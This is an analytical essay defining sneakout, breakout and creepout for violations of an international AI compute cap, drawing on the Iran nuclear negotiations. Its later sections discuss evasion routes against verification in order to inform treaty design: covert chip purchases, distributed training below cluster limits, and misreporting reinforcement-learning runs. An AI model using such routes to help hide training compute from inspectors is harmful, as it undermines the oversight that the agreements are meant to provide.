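# Sneakout and Breakout: Covert and Open Ways to Violate an AI Compute Cap

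## What a compute cap is and the two ways to break it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the number of chips that one actor may run together for training. States that fear very capable AI systems, or the consequences of a race to build them, would promise each other to stay below the limit, and each would want a way to check on the others. A state or firm could break the cap through sneakout, which means cheating in secret while claiming to comply, or through breakout, which means openly ending compliance and racing past the limit. Both terms come from arms control, especially the nuclear talks with Iran.

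### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs data through it, compares the output with what it should have been, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. For language models, a common rule of thumb puts this total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

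Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable working assumption. At that rate, one H100 performs roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 H100s or about 290 days on 10,000.

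Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so people who write about caps convert them all into H100-equivalents. A chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. The conversion is a little rough because a newer chip may be far faster than an H100 in one number format and only somewhat faster in another, so a treaty would need an agreed table of conversion rates.

The compute used to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. At that pace, it grows about a thousandfold in five years.

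### Why count chips

Building a frontier model requires chips, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data are both easy to copy. An algorithm can leave a laboratory on a memory stick or in the head of an engineer who changes jobs, so inspectors can't establish how many copies exist in another country.

A chip has a physical location and comes from a factory that somebody can monitor. It also needs power, and a hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for governing compute on these physical facts. Outsiders can detect large computing sites, governments can restrict who gets the hardware, and both can measure how much of it there is. According to the board, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a monitoring system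 would need the cooperation of relatively few parties.

A FLOP count is only an indirect measure of what people worry about, the finished model's capabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a run "sometimes a proxy for risk" and list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap gradually allows more capable models.

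### What a cap could limit

The most direct kind of cap limits the FLOP in a single training run. Some domestic laws already use this measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it doesn't forbid training them. A cap on runs is hard to check because inspectors have to know what the chips did as well as how many there are. It also needs a rule for where a run begins and ends, since a developer could otherwise stop just short of the limit and resume later under another project name. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, but they say future agreements may also have to cover post-training (the later stages that refine the model) and inference (running the finished model).

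A cap could instead limit the size of a cluster, meaning the number of chips that work together on one job. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables, which is simpler than reconstructing a computation. However, a cluster cap restricts speed rather than total computation. On the figures above, a country that may link no more than 10,000 H100s can still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months if nothing else stops it. The chips can also be spread across several sites that exchange results over a network and act as one large cluster, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centres may be necessary.

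One remedy they find promising is to restrict the chips' connections. Engineers would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow very little data in or out of the group. A chatbot's answers to its users are small enough to pass through, but the updates that chips exchange during training would be too large.

The bluntest compute cap limits the total stock of AI chips that a country or firm may hold. Enforcing it requires counting the chips but not knowing what any of them is doing. However, the chips that train models also serve them to customers, so a limit low enough to rule out a forbidden training run would greatly reduce ordinary use.

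### Declared facilities, undeclared ones, and how outsiders check

Under any of these caps, each party would report its relevant data centres to the others and open them to agreed monitoring. These sites are its declared facilities. An undeclared facility is one that the party should have reported but did not. An agreement will probably exempt small sites, and leaving an exempt site unreported is not a violation.

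The basic tool at a declared facility is on-site inspection. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, international inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that the chips stay where they are. This requires access but no new technology. A more advanced alternative would verify each chip's location by having it exchange signals with servers around the world. The time a reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. The weak point is the secret cryptographic key the chip uses to sign its replies, because someone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

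Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, so Scher and Thiergart propose that the data centre keep a register of its jobs and that inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP per run and a site has 20,000 H100-equivalents, which can do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would have to account for around 86 per cent of the site's chip time over that period to rule out a violation there, and more if the unexplained hours at several sites could add up to one run. Diversion means cheating with declared hardware, either by using the chips for forbidden work on site or by moving them out of the monitored building.

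Inspectors can go only where the host country lets them in. Elsewhere, a state relies on what arms-control treaties call national technical means: its own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence tools that don't need the consent of the country being observed. Satellite images can show a new building, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, but not which program is running inside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search for secret data centres would be dependable and would rather track chips from the factory onward, though in practice they want both kinds of monitoring.

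Cameras and chip counts could start at once if governments agreed to them, but most of the other methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey need years of research first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on verification devices built into the hardware ranged from optimistic estimates of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that they are impossible. The board also notes that developers can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction, which locks on chips can't prevent by themselves.

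### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international cap on training compute appears to be in force. Researchers have written proposals, including AI 2040 Plan A and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The governments of the United States and China, the two that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about a cap.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They formalized the arrangement when President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical. In them, the two governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel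 for alerting each other to AI incidents, and they promise another exchange in or by November. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", because President Donald Trump dislikes the usual term. Neither text mentions a limit on training or a right to inspect.

Expectations for the next round were similar. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary drawing on conversations with people close to the talks, listed a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a wider role for other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

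Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of 3 December, the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

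None of this suggests that a treaty is near. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

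The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended those restrictions to remote use of certain chips and servers, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A compute cap would bind both sides, whereas export controls limit a rival's compute without its agreement.

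In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to pace the development of frontier AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would define thresholds at which the automation of AI research becomes severely dangerous. Past such a threshold, they would not cap compute but would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing systems. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement later. Laboratories have also paused some of their own training this year, but a firm can end such a pause whenever it wants, and the pause gives a foreign government nothing to inspect.

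### Two examples

In a sneakout, a party secretly breaks the cap while appearing to comply. Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run is in force and one party has declared five data centres. Inspectors visit them, the chip counts match the register, and the government reports full compliance every quarter. But over two years, front companies have also bought 15,000 H100-equivalents abroad, a few hundred at a time, and technicians have installed them in a disused aluminium works that already has a heavy power supply. The state uses them to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the limit, which takes a little over three months on the working figures above. If nobody finds the building, the other parties go on believing that the cap holds.

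Another party has no secret site and breaks the cap openly, which is called a breakout. Its government announces that the agreement no longer serves its security, expels the inspectors and cuts the camera feeds. By that evening, engineers at its declared data centres are switching chips that the other parties have already counted from ordinary commercial work to one run far above the cap. Suppose the run takes five months. The other governments know on the first day that something is wrong, but their time to act is whatever remains of the five months after they confirm what is happening and settle on a response.

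## Where the distinction comes from: the Iran nuclear negotiations

The term "breakout" entered arms control during the Cold War and at first covered both open exit and secret cheating. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper from the same month, argued that the United States could "break out" of the treaty by invoking an overriding national interest if the threat to its forces grew. About four years later, William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, drafted a report called *Breakout* for the US arms-control agency. *Breakout* distinguished verification, which establishes whether a state is keeping its promises, from "breakout warning", which concerned the dangers that would follow if an agreement lapsed,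 a party renounced it, or a party violated it on a massive scale, whether openly or in secret.

The word soon reached the newspapers. The Wall Street Journal's *Soviet ABM Breakout* (1983) used it for suspected Soviet violations. By the end of the century, some specialists were treating the two dangers separately. *Verifying Deep Reductions In Nuclear Forces* (1999) calls for a verification system that could detect both "cheating" and "preparations for a break-out".

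"Sneak-out" is a much newer term. The earliest traceable dated use is in a 2013 book by Gary Samore, who had just left his post as President Obama's coordinator for arms control and weapons of mass destruction. EA WorldView, a news site critical of American claims about Iran, quotes the book as referring to "several basic 'sneak-out' options". By September 2014, Reuters was explaining the term to general readers as secretly building an enrichment plant unknown to UN inspectors. Usage remained loose, however, and one Washington Institute study from before the nuclear deal called the secret route "clandestine breakout".

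### How to calculate a nuclear breakout time

In 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal and began negotiating a lasting one. The central question was how much uranium enrichment capacity Iran could keep.

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 4 to 5 per cent, and weapons generally require about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas fast enough to separate the heavier isotope from the lighter one. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades. Iran's have about 170 centrifuges each.

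Breakout time is how long it takes, once production begins, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Olli Heinonen set out the calculation in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which the Washington Institute published shortly before the 2015 deal. Heinonen is a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

The calculation starts with the amount of material needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at about 27 kilograms (others use 25). Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, or SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Iran was running about 9,000 of them, so at the higher rate it could produce enough for a bomb in six to seven months. If it also switched on its 9,000 idle machines,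 the time would halve.

This assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. Material that is already partly enriched has had much of the work done to it, so a simple version of the full calculation is:

T = W × (1 − f) ÷ (N × s)

Here W is the 5,000 SWU, f is the share of the work already done, N is the number of centrifuges and s is the yearly output of each. The value of f rises surprisingly fast. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 845 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent, but only about another 148 to get from there to 90 per cent. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, gives the amounts of feed material needed for one bomb and some of the shares of work already done:

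| Feed material | Uranium hexafluoride needed for one bomb | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 5,000 kg | none |
| Low-enriched uranium | about 1,000 kg | about 75% (at 4.5% enrichment) |
| 20% enriched | about 200 kg | about 90% |
| 60% enriched | about 60 kg | not given |

Iran had between 7.5 and 8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. Heinonen cut his estimate for 9,000 centrifuges to three months, assuming Iran used this uranium as feed. The formula would give a shorter time, but it leaves out practical delays such as reconfiguring the cascades.

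The result depends heavily on such assumptions. Both of the following estimates assume that Iran kept 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen calculated a breakout time of seven to eight months with 6,500 IR-1s, and the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, calculated a year with 6,000. The small difference in the number of machines can't explain that gap. Part of it may come from the assumed output per machine, since using 0.75 SWU instead of 1 lengthens every estimate by a third.

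### Why a year

Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate in April 2014 that Iran's breakout time was about two months. Gareth Porter reported for Common Dreams that Kerry wanted more than a year but suggested he might settle for six to twelve months. The argument for a longer breakout time was that other governments needed time to discover a violation, agree on what it meant and respond.

Heinonen estimated how long the first part would take. If Iran did not hide its work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran concealed the work, inspectors would depend on laboratory analysis of particles collected at the site. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least another month. By then, Iran would have finished if its breakout time were two months,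 but would still need about nine more months if its breakout time were a year.

In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, his 2014 Senate testimony, David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that a short breakout time would leave military action as the only available response. His institute nevertheless thought that six months would be enough under certain conditions. Breakout calculations give no particular reason to choose twelve months. Robert Einhorn, who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation until 2013, said that the choice would "come down to a political judgment" and that others were proposing anything from under six months to two years. Samore said more bluntly, in a remark quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, that the administration needed a year "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

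Samore also had a practical explanation for the attention to breakout. Analysts can estimate how fast a plant will produce uranium only if they know how many centrifuges it has and of which type. They know this for declared plants but not for secret ones. Breakout time therefore became the test of any deal, even though Samore considered a dash for a single bomb "an implausible scenario".

Critics and supporters of a deal both questioned the value of the extra months. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), which favoured an agreement, pointed out that American aircraft could strike within days, so whether breakout took six months or twenty-four made little practical difference. Gary Gambill, who opposed the deal taking shape, made much the same point for FPRI. He doubted that diplomacy could stop a government that had already begun racing for a bomb, and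 thought the prospect of a prompt attack might deter it better. If they are right, the length of a breakout matters less than whether anyone is prepared to use force. Albright's case for a longer period depends on sanctions and negotiations having a real chance of working once the race has started.

The figure also leaves out the steps after enrichment. Crisis Group estimated that turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take another 6 to 18 months. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in 2010 that it would take three or four years, including the work of fitting a weapon to a missile. A country with only one bomb would also have none left to deter an attack if it used that bomb in a test.

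### The case for worrying about sneakout instead

American intelligence agencies had expected Iran to take the secret route since at least 2007, when their National Intelligence Estimate judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran "probably would use covert facilities" to make uranium for a weapon. EA WorldView complained that journalists had taken this line out of context, because the same estimate concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The two findings are compatible, because the agencies could believe that Iran had stopped trying to build a bomb and still expect it to use covert facilities if it started again.

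James Acton's *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) turned this expectation into a negotiating strategy. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had secretly done nuclear work they were obliged to report, and none had openly tried to divert declared material while inspectors were watching. Acton thought this was rational because the IAEA is very good at monitoring what it knows about but much less good at finding what it doesn't.

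He therefore wanted the United States to compromise on the number of centrifuges and ask for more transparency in return. Iran could let inspectors take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feedstock, and interview scientists without minders. He also suspected that Iran's negotiators, who had little freedom to compromise on centrifuge numbers, might be able to offer more on transparency.

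Acton's list is good evidence that states prefer to cheat in secret when their declared plants are under inspection, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the rules changed. It has only six cases, and it can include only violators whom the IAEA caught. It is also little evidence of what states do after a secret programme is discovered. North Korea, for example, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly. Perhaps most importantly, states may avoid diverting declared material because monitoring and limits make it unattractive. If negotiators relaxed those limits because past violators had cheated in secret, more states might divert declared material.

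### The replies, and the example of Fordow

One reply was that a secret programme is slow, because the state has to build and equip a plant without being noticed. According to Common Dreams, specialists generally acknowledge that this takes much longer than an open breakout. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, testified in 2013 that a secret attempt was almost certain to be detected. Heinonen was less confident. The Soviet centrifuge programme had escaped detection for years despite a huge intelligence effort, and South Africa built nuclear weapons and destroyed them before the IAEA saw the programme.

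A second reply concerned the consequences of getting caught, and its main example was Iran's plant at Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. According to Samore, Iran's leaders approved a plan around 1999 to make five nuclear weapons by 2004, using uranium enriched at a secret plant at Fordow. Iran suspended most of the plan in 2003, after an exile group had exposed other secret work. Iran resumed tunnelling in 2006, according to Acton, and later began preparing the halls for centrifuges. It told the IAEA about the plant only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it.

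The chronology is disputed. American officials said at the time that construction of the facility had begun before April 2007. But Common Dreams (2009) noted that, by a senior official's own account, US intelligence had long been watching the tunnels but saw work consistent with an enrichment plant only in early 2009. Iran's atomic energy chief said his agency had taken over the site, a military ammunition dump, in 2008. Whichever date is right, American agencies knew about the tunnel complex well before they knew its purpose.

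Albright argued that the exposure had hurt Iran badly. Russia became much more critical, and damaging sanctions became easier to agree on. He expected Iran to be reluctant to take the same risk again and to instead build up its declared programme, which it could present as civilian. It could decide later whether to misuse the declared plants, build secret ones, or do both.

Albright saw this as a reason to insist on low centrifuge numbers even if one feared a sneakout. A secret plant needs centrifuges, along with people and factories to make them, and a large declared programme provides all of these. FPRI adds that a large programme makes it easier to hide illicit purchases among legitimate ones. This is a better reply to Acton than the claim that covert routes are slow, because it shows that a cap on declared capacity can hinder both routes. Chips are like centrifuges here, since they work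 equally well in a secret building. However, the argument doesn't contradict Acton's main recommendation, and Albright also wanted inspections that went beyond the IAEA's existing powers.

Iran kept the Fordow plant as a declared facility after the secret came out. Gambill considered it the only site where a breakout could survive air strikes, because it was buried so deep.

### What the 2015 deal did about each route

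The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, addressed both routes. It countered breakout by limiting the two main quantities in the formula. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, down from the roughly 18,000 it had installed. At 1 SWU a year each, they would take almost exactly a year to do 5,000 SWU. Iran also had to cut its low-enriched stock from about 7,000 kilograms to 300 kilograms, less than a third of the feed for one bomb, and keep to that limit for fifteen years. It had to give up all its 20 per cent material. During those fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, or enrich any at Fordow. Separate limits on advanced centrifuges prevented Iran from replacing the permitted machines with the same number of more powerful ones.

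The deal relied on inspection of the whole supply chain to guard against sneakout. Middle East Forum's *Nuclear Creepout*, a critical article by Gambill from the week after the signing, describes a system designed to detect unreported uranium mining, illicit centrifuge production and the diversion of fissile material. A secret plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors who track both from the start of the supply chain have several chances to notice that some are missing. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* also lists a right to timely inspections at undeclared sites, and reporting and monitoring of the centrifuge programme that would continue through year 20, after the main limits on enrichment had expired.

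Some provisions made both sneakout and breakout harder. Limiting the number of centrifuges left fewer to divert, and supply-chain monitoring would also make it harder to prepare for a quick expansion at a declared plant. The deal let Iran keep most of its surplus centrifuges, but Iran had to disconnect them and store them under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Analysts disagreed about whether reconnecting them would take a few months or considerably longer. The official breakout estimate of one year assumed that Iran would not bring any of them back into use during that year.

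### Creepout

Gambill thought that creepout was a likelier danger than either breakout or sneakout. He defined it in *Nuclear Creepout* as a mixture of open and covert, legal and illicit activities that wear away the restrictions without provoking serious reprisals. To break out or sneak out, a government has to decide that it wants a bomb more than it wants the benefits of the deal, but it can creep out without ever making that choice.

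His main example was the 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium. Iran's centrifuges would keep producing it, so Iran had to keep diluting or exporting the surplus. Suppose a bottleneck meant 100 kilograms of surplus were always waiting to be processed or shipped, and a truck drivers' strike occasionally raised this to 200. Nobody would abandon the agreement over that, but a breakout that began at one of those peaks would take about a month less. He thought the penalties made the problem worse, because the only serious one was the return of all UN sanctions, which governments would hesitate to use for a small offence.

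Samore uses the term more narrowly, for a gradual expansion of declared plants under IAEA monitoring, and applies it to what Iran did after the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In May 2019, it announced that it would exceed them one at a time, every two months, and that it would reverse each step if the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief. The first steps were small, such as enriching to 5 per cent instead of 3.67. In 2021, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent at Fordow, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent at Natanz, after a sabotage attack widely attributed to Israel. Britain, France and Germany threatened to bring back UN sanctions but held off for fear of upsetting talks to restore the deal. By mid-2022, the breakout time had fallen from about a year to a few weeks.

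Samore still thought a successful sneakout would be safer for Iran than a breakout, since the outside world would learn of the weapons only once they existed. But foreign agencies had penetrated the nuclear programme so thoroughly that he doubted Iran could keep a new plant secret, and he expected it to keep advancing in small steps. The period is an imperfect example of cheating, because the United States had abandoned its side of the bargain first and Iran announced most of what it did. But it shows how far a party can go in small, visible steps when each one seems too minor to justify a crisis.

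### The strikes of 2025

Creeping did not protect Iran indefinitely. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned in September, about six years after Iran first exceeded a limit. This delay supports Gambill's prediction that governments would be slow to use the heaviest penalty.

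We learned less about breakout from the attacks. There was no public evidence that Iran had begun to make weapons-grade uranium, so nobody learned whether inspectors would have detected a breakout in time or whether a year's warning would have helped. The attacks do suggest that a state with a very short breakout time risks being attacked before it has decided to break out.

The strikes also do not settle the argument about sneakout. They exposed no finished secret enrichment plant, but the same would be true if one existed and had stayed hidden. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. By Samore's figures, a secret plant would need about 60 kilograms of this material, as hexafluoride, for each bomb, compared with 5,000 kilograms of natural uranium. A stock that Iran had built up openly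 could therefore make a later covert programme much smaller and harder to find.

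## Defining sneakout and breakout for AI compute

Specialists on Iran usually distinguished breakout from sneakout by where the enrichment would happen. In Samore's scheme, a state breaks out at its declared plants and sneaks out at secret ones. Even breakout is partly covert in this scheme, because he expects Iran to hide the work at its declared plants for as long as it can. This matters little for uranium, since inspectors who regularly visit a declared plant would probably notice soon anyway. The scheme is less suited to chips, because a known data centre can switch to a forbidden training run without any change to the building.

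Writers on AI have not agreed on an alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the MIRI draft agreement, defines breakout as a party's attempt to create superintelligence "before anyone else can stop them". It does not specify whether the attempt is secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, uses "breakout" for a secret advance that the rival does not respond to, which Samore would probably call a sneakout.

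### Two questions

Two questions separate the routes more reliably. Is the actor hiding the violation from the other parties, and does the agreement still bind it?

In a sneakout, an actor still bound by the agreement secretly exceeds the cap while claiming to comply. In a breakout, an actor openly stops complying, with or without formally withdrawing, and rushes to exceed the cap.

| What the actor does | Does it hide the work? | Does the agreement still bind it? | Name |
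|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the cap in secret while remaining a party | Yes | Yes | Sneakout |
| Breaks the cap openly while remaining a party | No | Yes | Breakout, in breach |
| Leaves lawfully, then races | No | No | Breakout, after lawful exit |
| Gives notice, then breaks the cap in secret before the notice expires | Yes | Yes | Covert preparation with open exit |

"Breakout" covers both open breach and lawful exit because in both cases the other governments know that a race has begun and have limited time to respond. A race after a lawful exit is not strictly a violation, however, and this affects what they can do. They can invoke the agreement's own penalties against a party in breach, but a state that has left lawfully can reply that it no longer owes them anything.

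A withdrawing party normally remains bound until its notice period ends, so a secret run during that period is legally the same as any other sneakout. It has a separate name because the other parties already expect a race and are planning around the date the notice expires, and the secret run brings the finish closer than they think. The name also covers secret violations that begin before the notice, if their purpose is to shorten a later open race. Secret preparations that break no rule, such as building a power station, are not violations, and neither is secret training by a state that has already left lawfully.

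A violation counts as hidden if the actor tries to conceal it, even if others find out. If an intelligence agency detects a secret run in its first week, the run is still a sneakout for as long as the government responsible denies it. If that government then admits the run and continues it, the sneakout becomes a breakout that benefits from the progress already made in secret.

A breakout also requires the actor to race past the cap, so a state that withdraws but trains nothing larger than before has not broken out. A government that expels the inspectors and then does nothing visible is harder to classify. It has openly broken the monitoring rules, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is exceeding the cap. Other governments would probably have to treat this as a breakout, although they might be wrong.

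The distinction matters in practice because a defence against one route may be useless against the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, more forceful ways of disrupting the work.

### Hard cases

Suppose an operator tells inspectors that all 20,000 chips in a declared data centre are used to answer customers' questions, when half are training a model above the cap. This is a breakout under Samore's test, because the site is declared, but a sneakout through diversion under the two questions, because the party is bound and is hiding the run. The other governments therefore don't know they have anything to respond to. The location still matters to the cheater, because a declared site offers more chips but brings closer scrutiny. *Verifying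 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about and monitor the large clusters, while covert violators might have small secret ones.

A sneakout can also combine declared and undeclared sites. In his fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Heinonen described how Iran could make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finish enriching it at a smaller secret one. Similarly, a developer could train a model to just under the cap at a declared data centre, then copy it to an undeclared site and continue training there. If the cap applies to the model's total training compute, the sneakout begins when that total passes the cap.

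When a developer splits a run into pieces that are each legal, whether it violates the cap depends on whether the cap applies to the total. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³, but neither its definitions nor its article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then carry out several post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. If the runs count together, a developer who hides the connection between them is sneaking out. If they don't, the developer has used a loophole without breaking any rule, and a state that does this repeatedly is closer to creepout. As a safeguard, the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so they could refuse the later ones.

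A developer can also split a run between buildings. The same draft requires parties to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who spreads thousands of chips across small groups, each below the limit, and trains one model over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, because its definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, so it is a sneakout however small each group is. But an inspector who finds one group will see a cluster that looks legal, and its owner can deny that there are others. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unregistered cluster, which it estimates would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many groups. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*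 (Rahman, 2026) likewise argues that regulators must design their rules with illicit distributed training in mind.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because it mixes training with the ordinary use of a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers generate rollouts with the same inference engines that serve customers, although generating rollouts differs from ordinary serving.

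Whether a reinforcement learning run is legal can depend on which parts of it count as training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, divides the cost of one big run into 43.8 per cent for rollouts, 43.5 per cent for parameter updates and 12.7 per cent for grading. The shares of FLOP may differ, but suppose a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP divides in the same way. It is twice the draft's limit for post-training if everything counts as training, but if only the updates count, the total is 8.7 × 10²² FLOP and the run is legal.

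Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that all three parts of a reinforcement learning run count. Under a treaty with a vaguer definition, a party might honestly count only the updates. If it explains its method and gives the other parties accurate figures, they have a dispute about the rules but not yet a sneakout or a breakout. The party is sneaking out if it registers the rollouts as customer service and conceals the updates, and breaking out if the body with authority to interpret the treaty rules against it and it openly expands the runs anyway. A party that wants time could also benefit from prolonging the dispute. Heinonen warned that Iran could argue for many months over what counted as a breach.

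An actor may also announce a run and deny that it breaks the rules. If its figures are accurate and the run is far above the cap, this is a breakout, because a breach can be open without a confession. A single announced run a few per cent over the limit is better described as creepout. If the actor announces 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ but uses 3 × 10²⁵, this is a sneakout, because the false figure conceals the violation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer could not plead a harmless purpose, because the parties would assume that any unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

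An actor can also deny that it is bound by an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. If a state with a similarly disputed withdrawal raced openly past a compute cap, it would be breaking out whether or not the withdrawal was valid. Governments could therefore agree that the state was breaking out even if they disagreed about whether this was legal.

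In the last case, a firm secretly exceeds the cap, and its government finds out but says nothing. The firm is sneaking out from the start, in violation of the domestic law that implements the agreement. Under the draft, a party that discovers a forbidden run must report it and halt it. If the government knowingly stays silent, it is hiding its own breach of that duty and has joined the sneakout. Taking a few days to confirm the facts would not count as sneakout. Without a duty to report, the government's position would depend on whether the rules of attribution treat the firm's conduct as an act of the state.

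### How far the nuclear analogy holds

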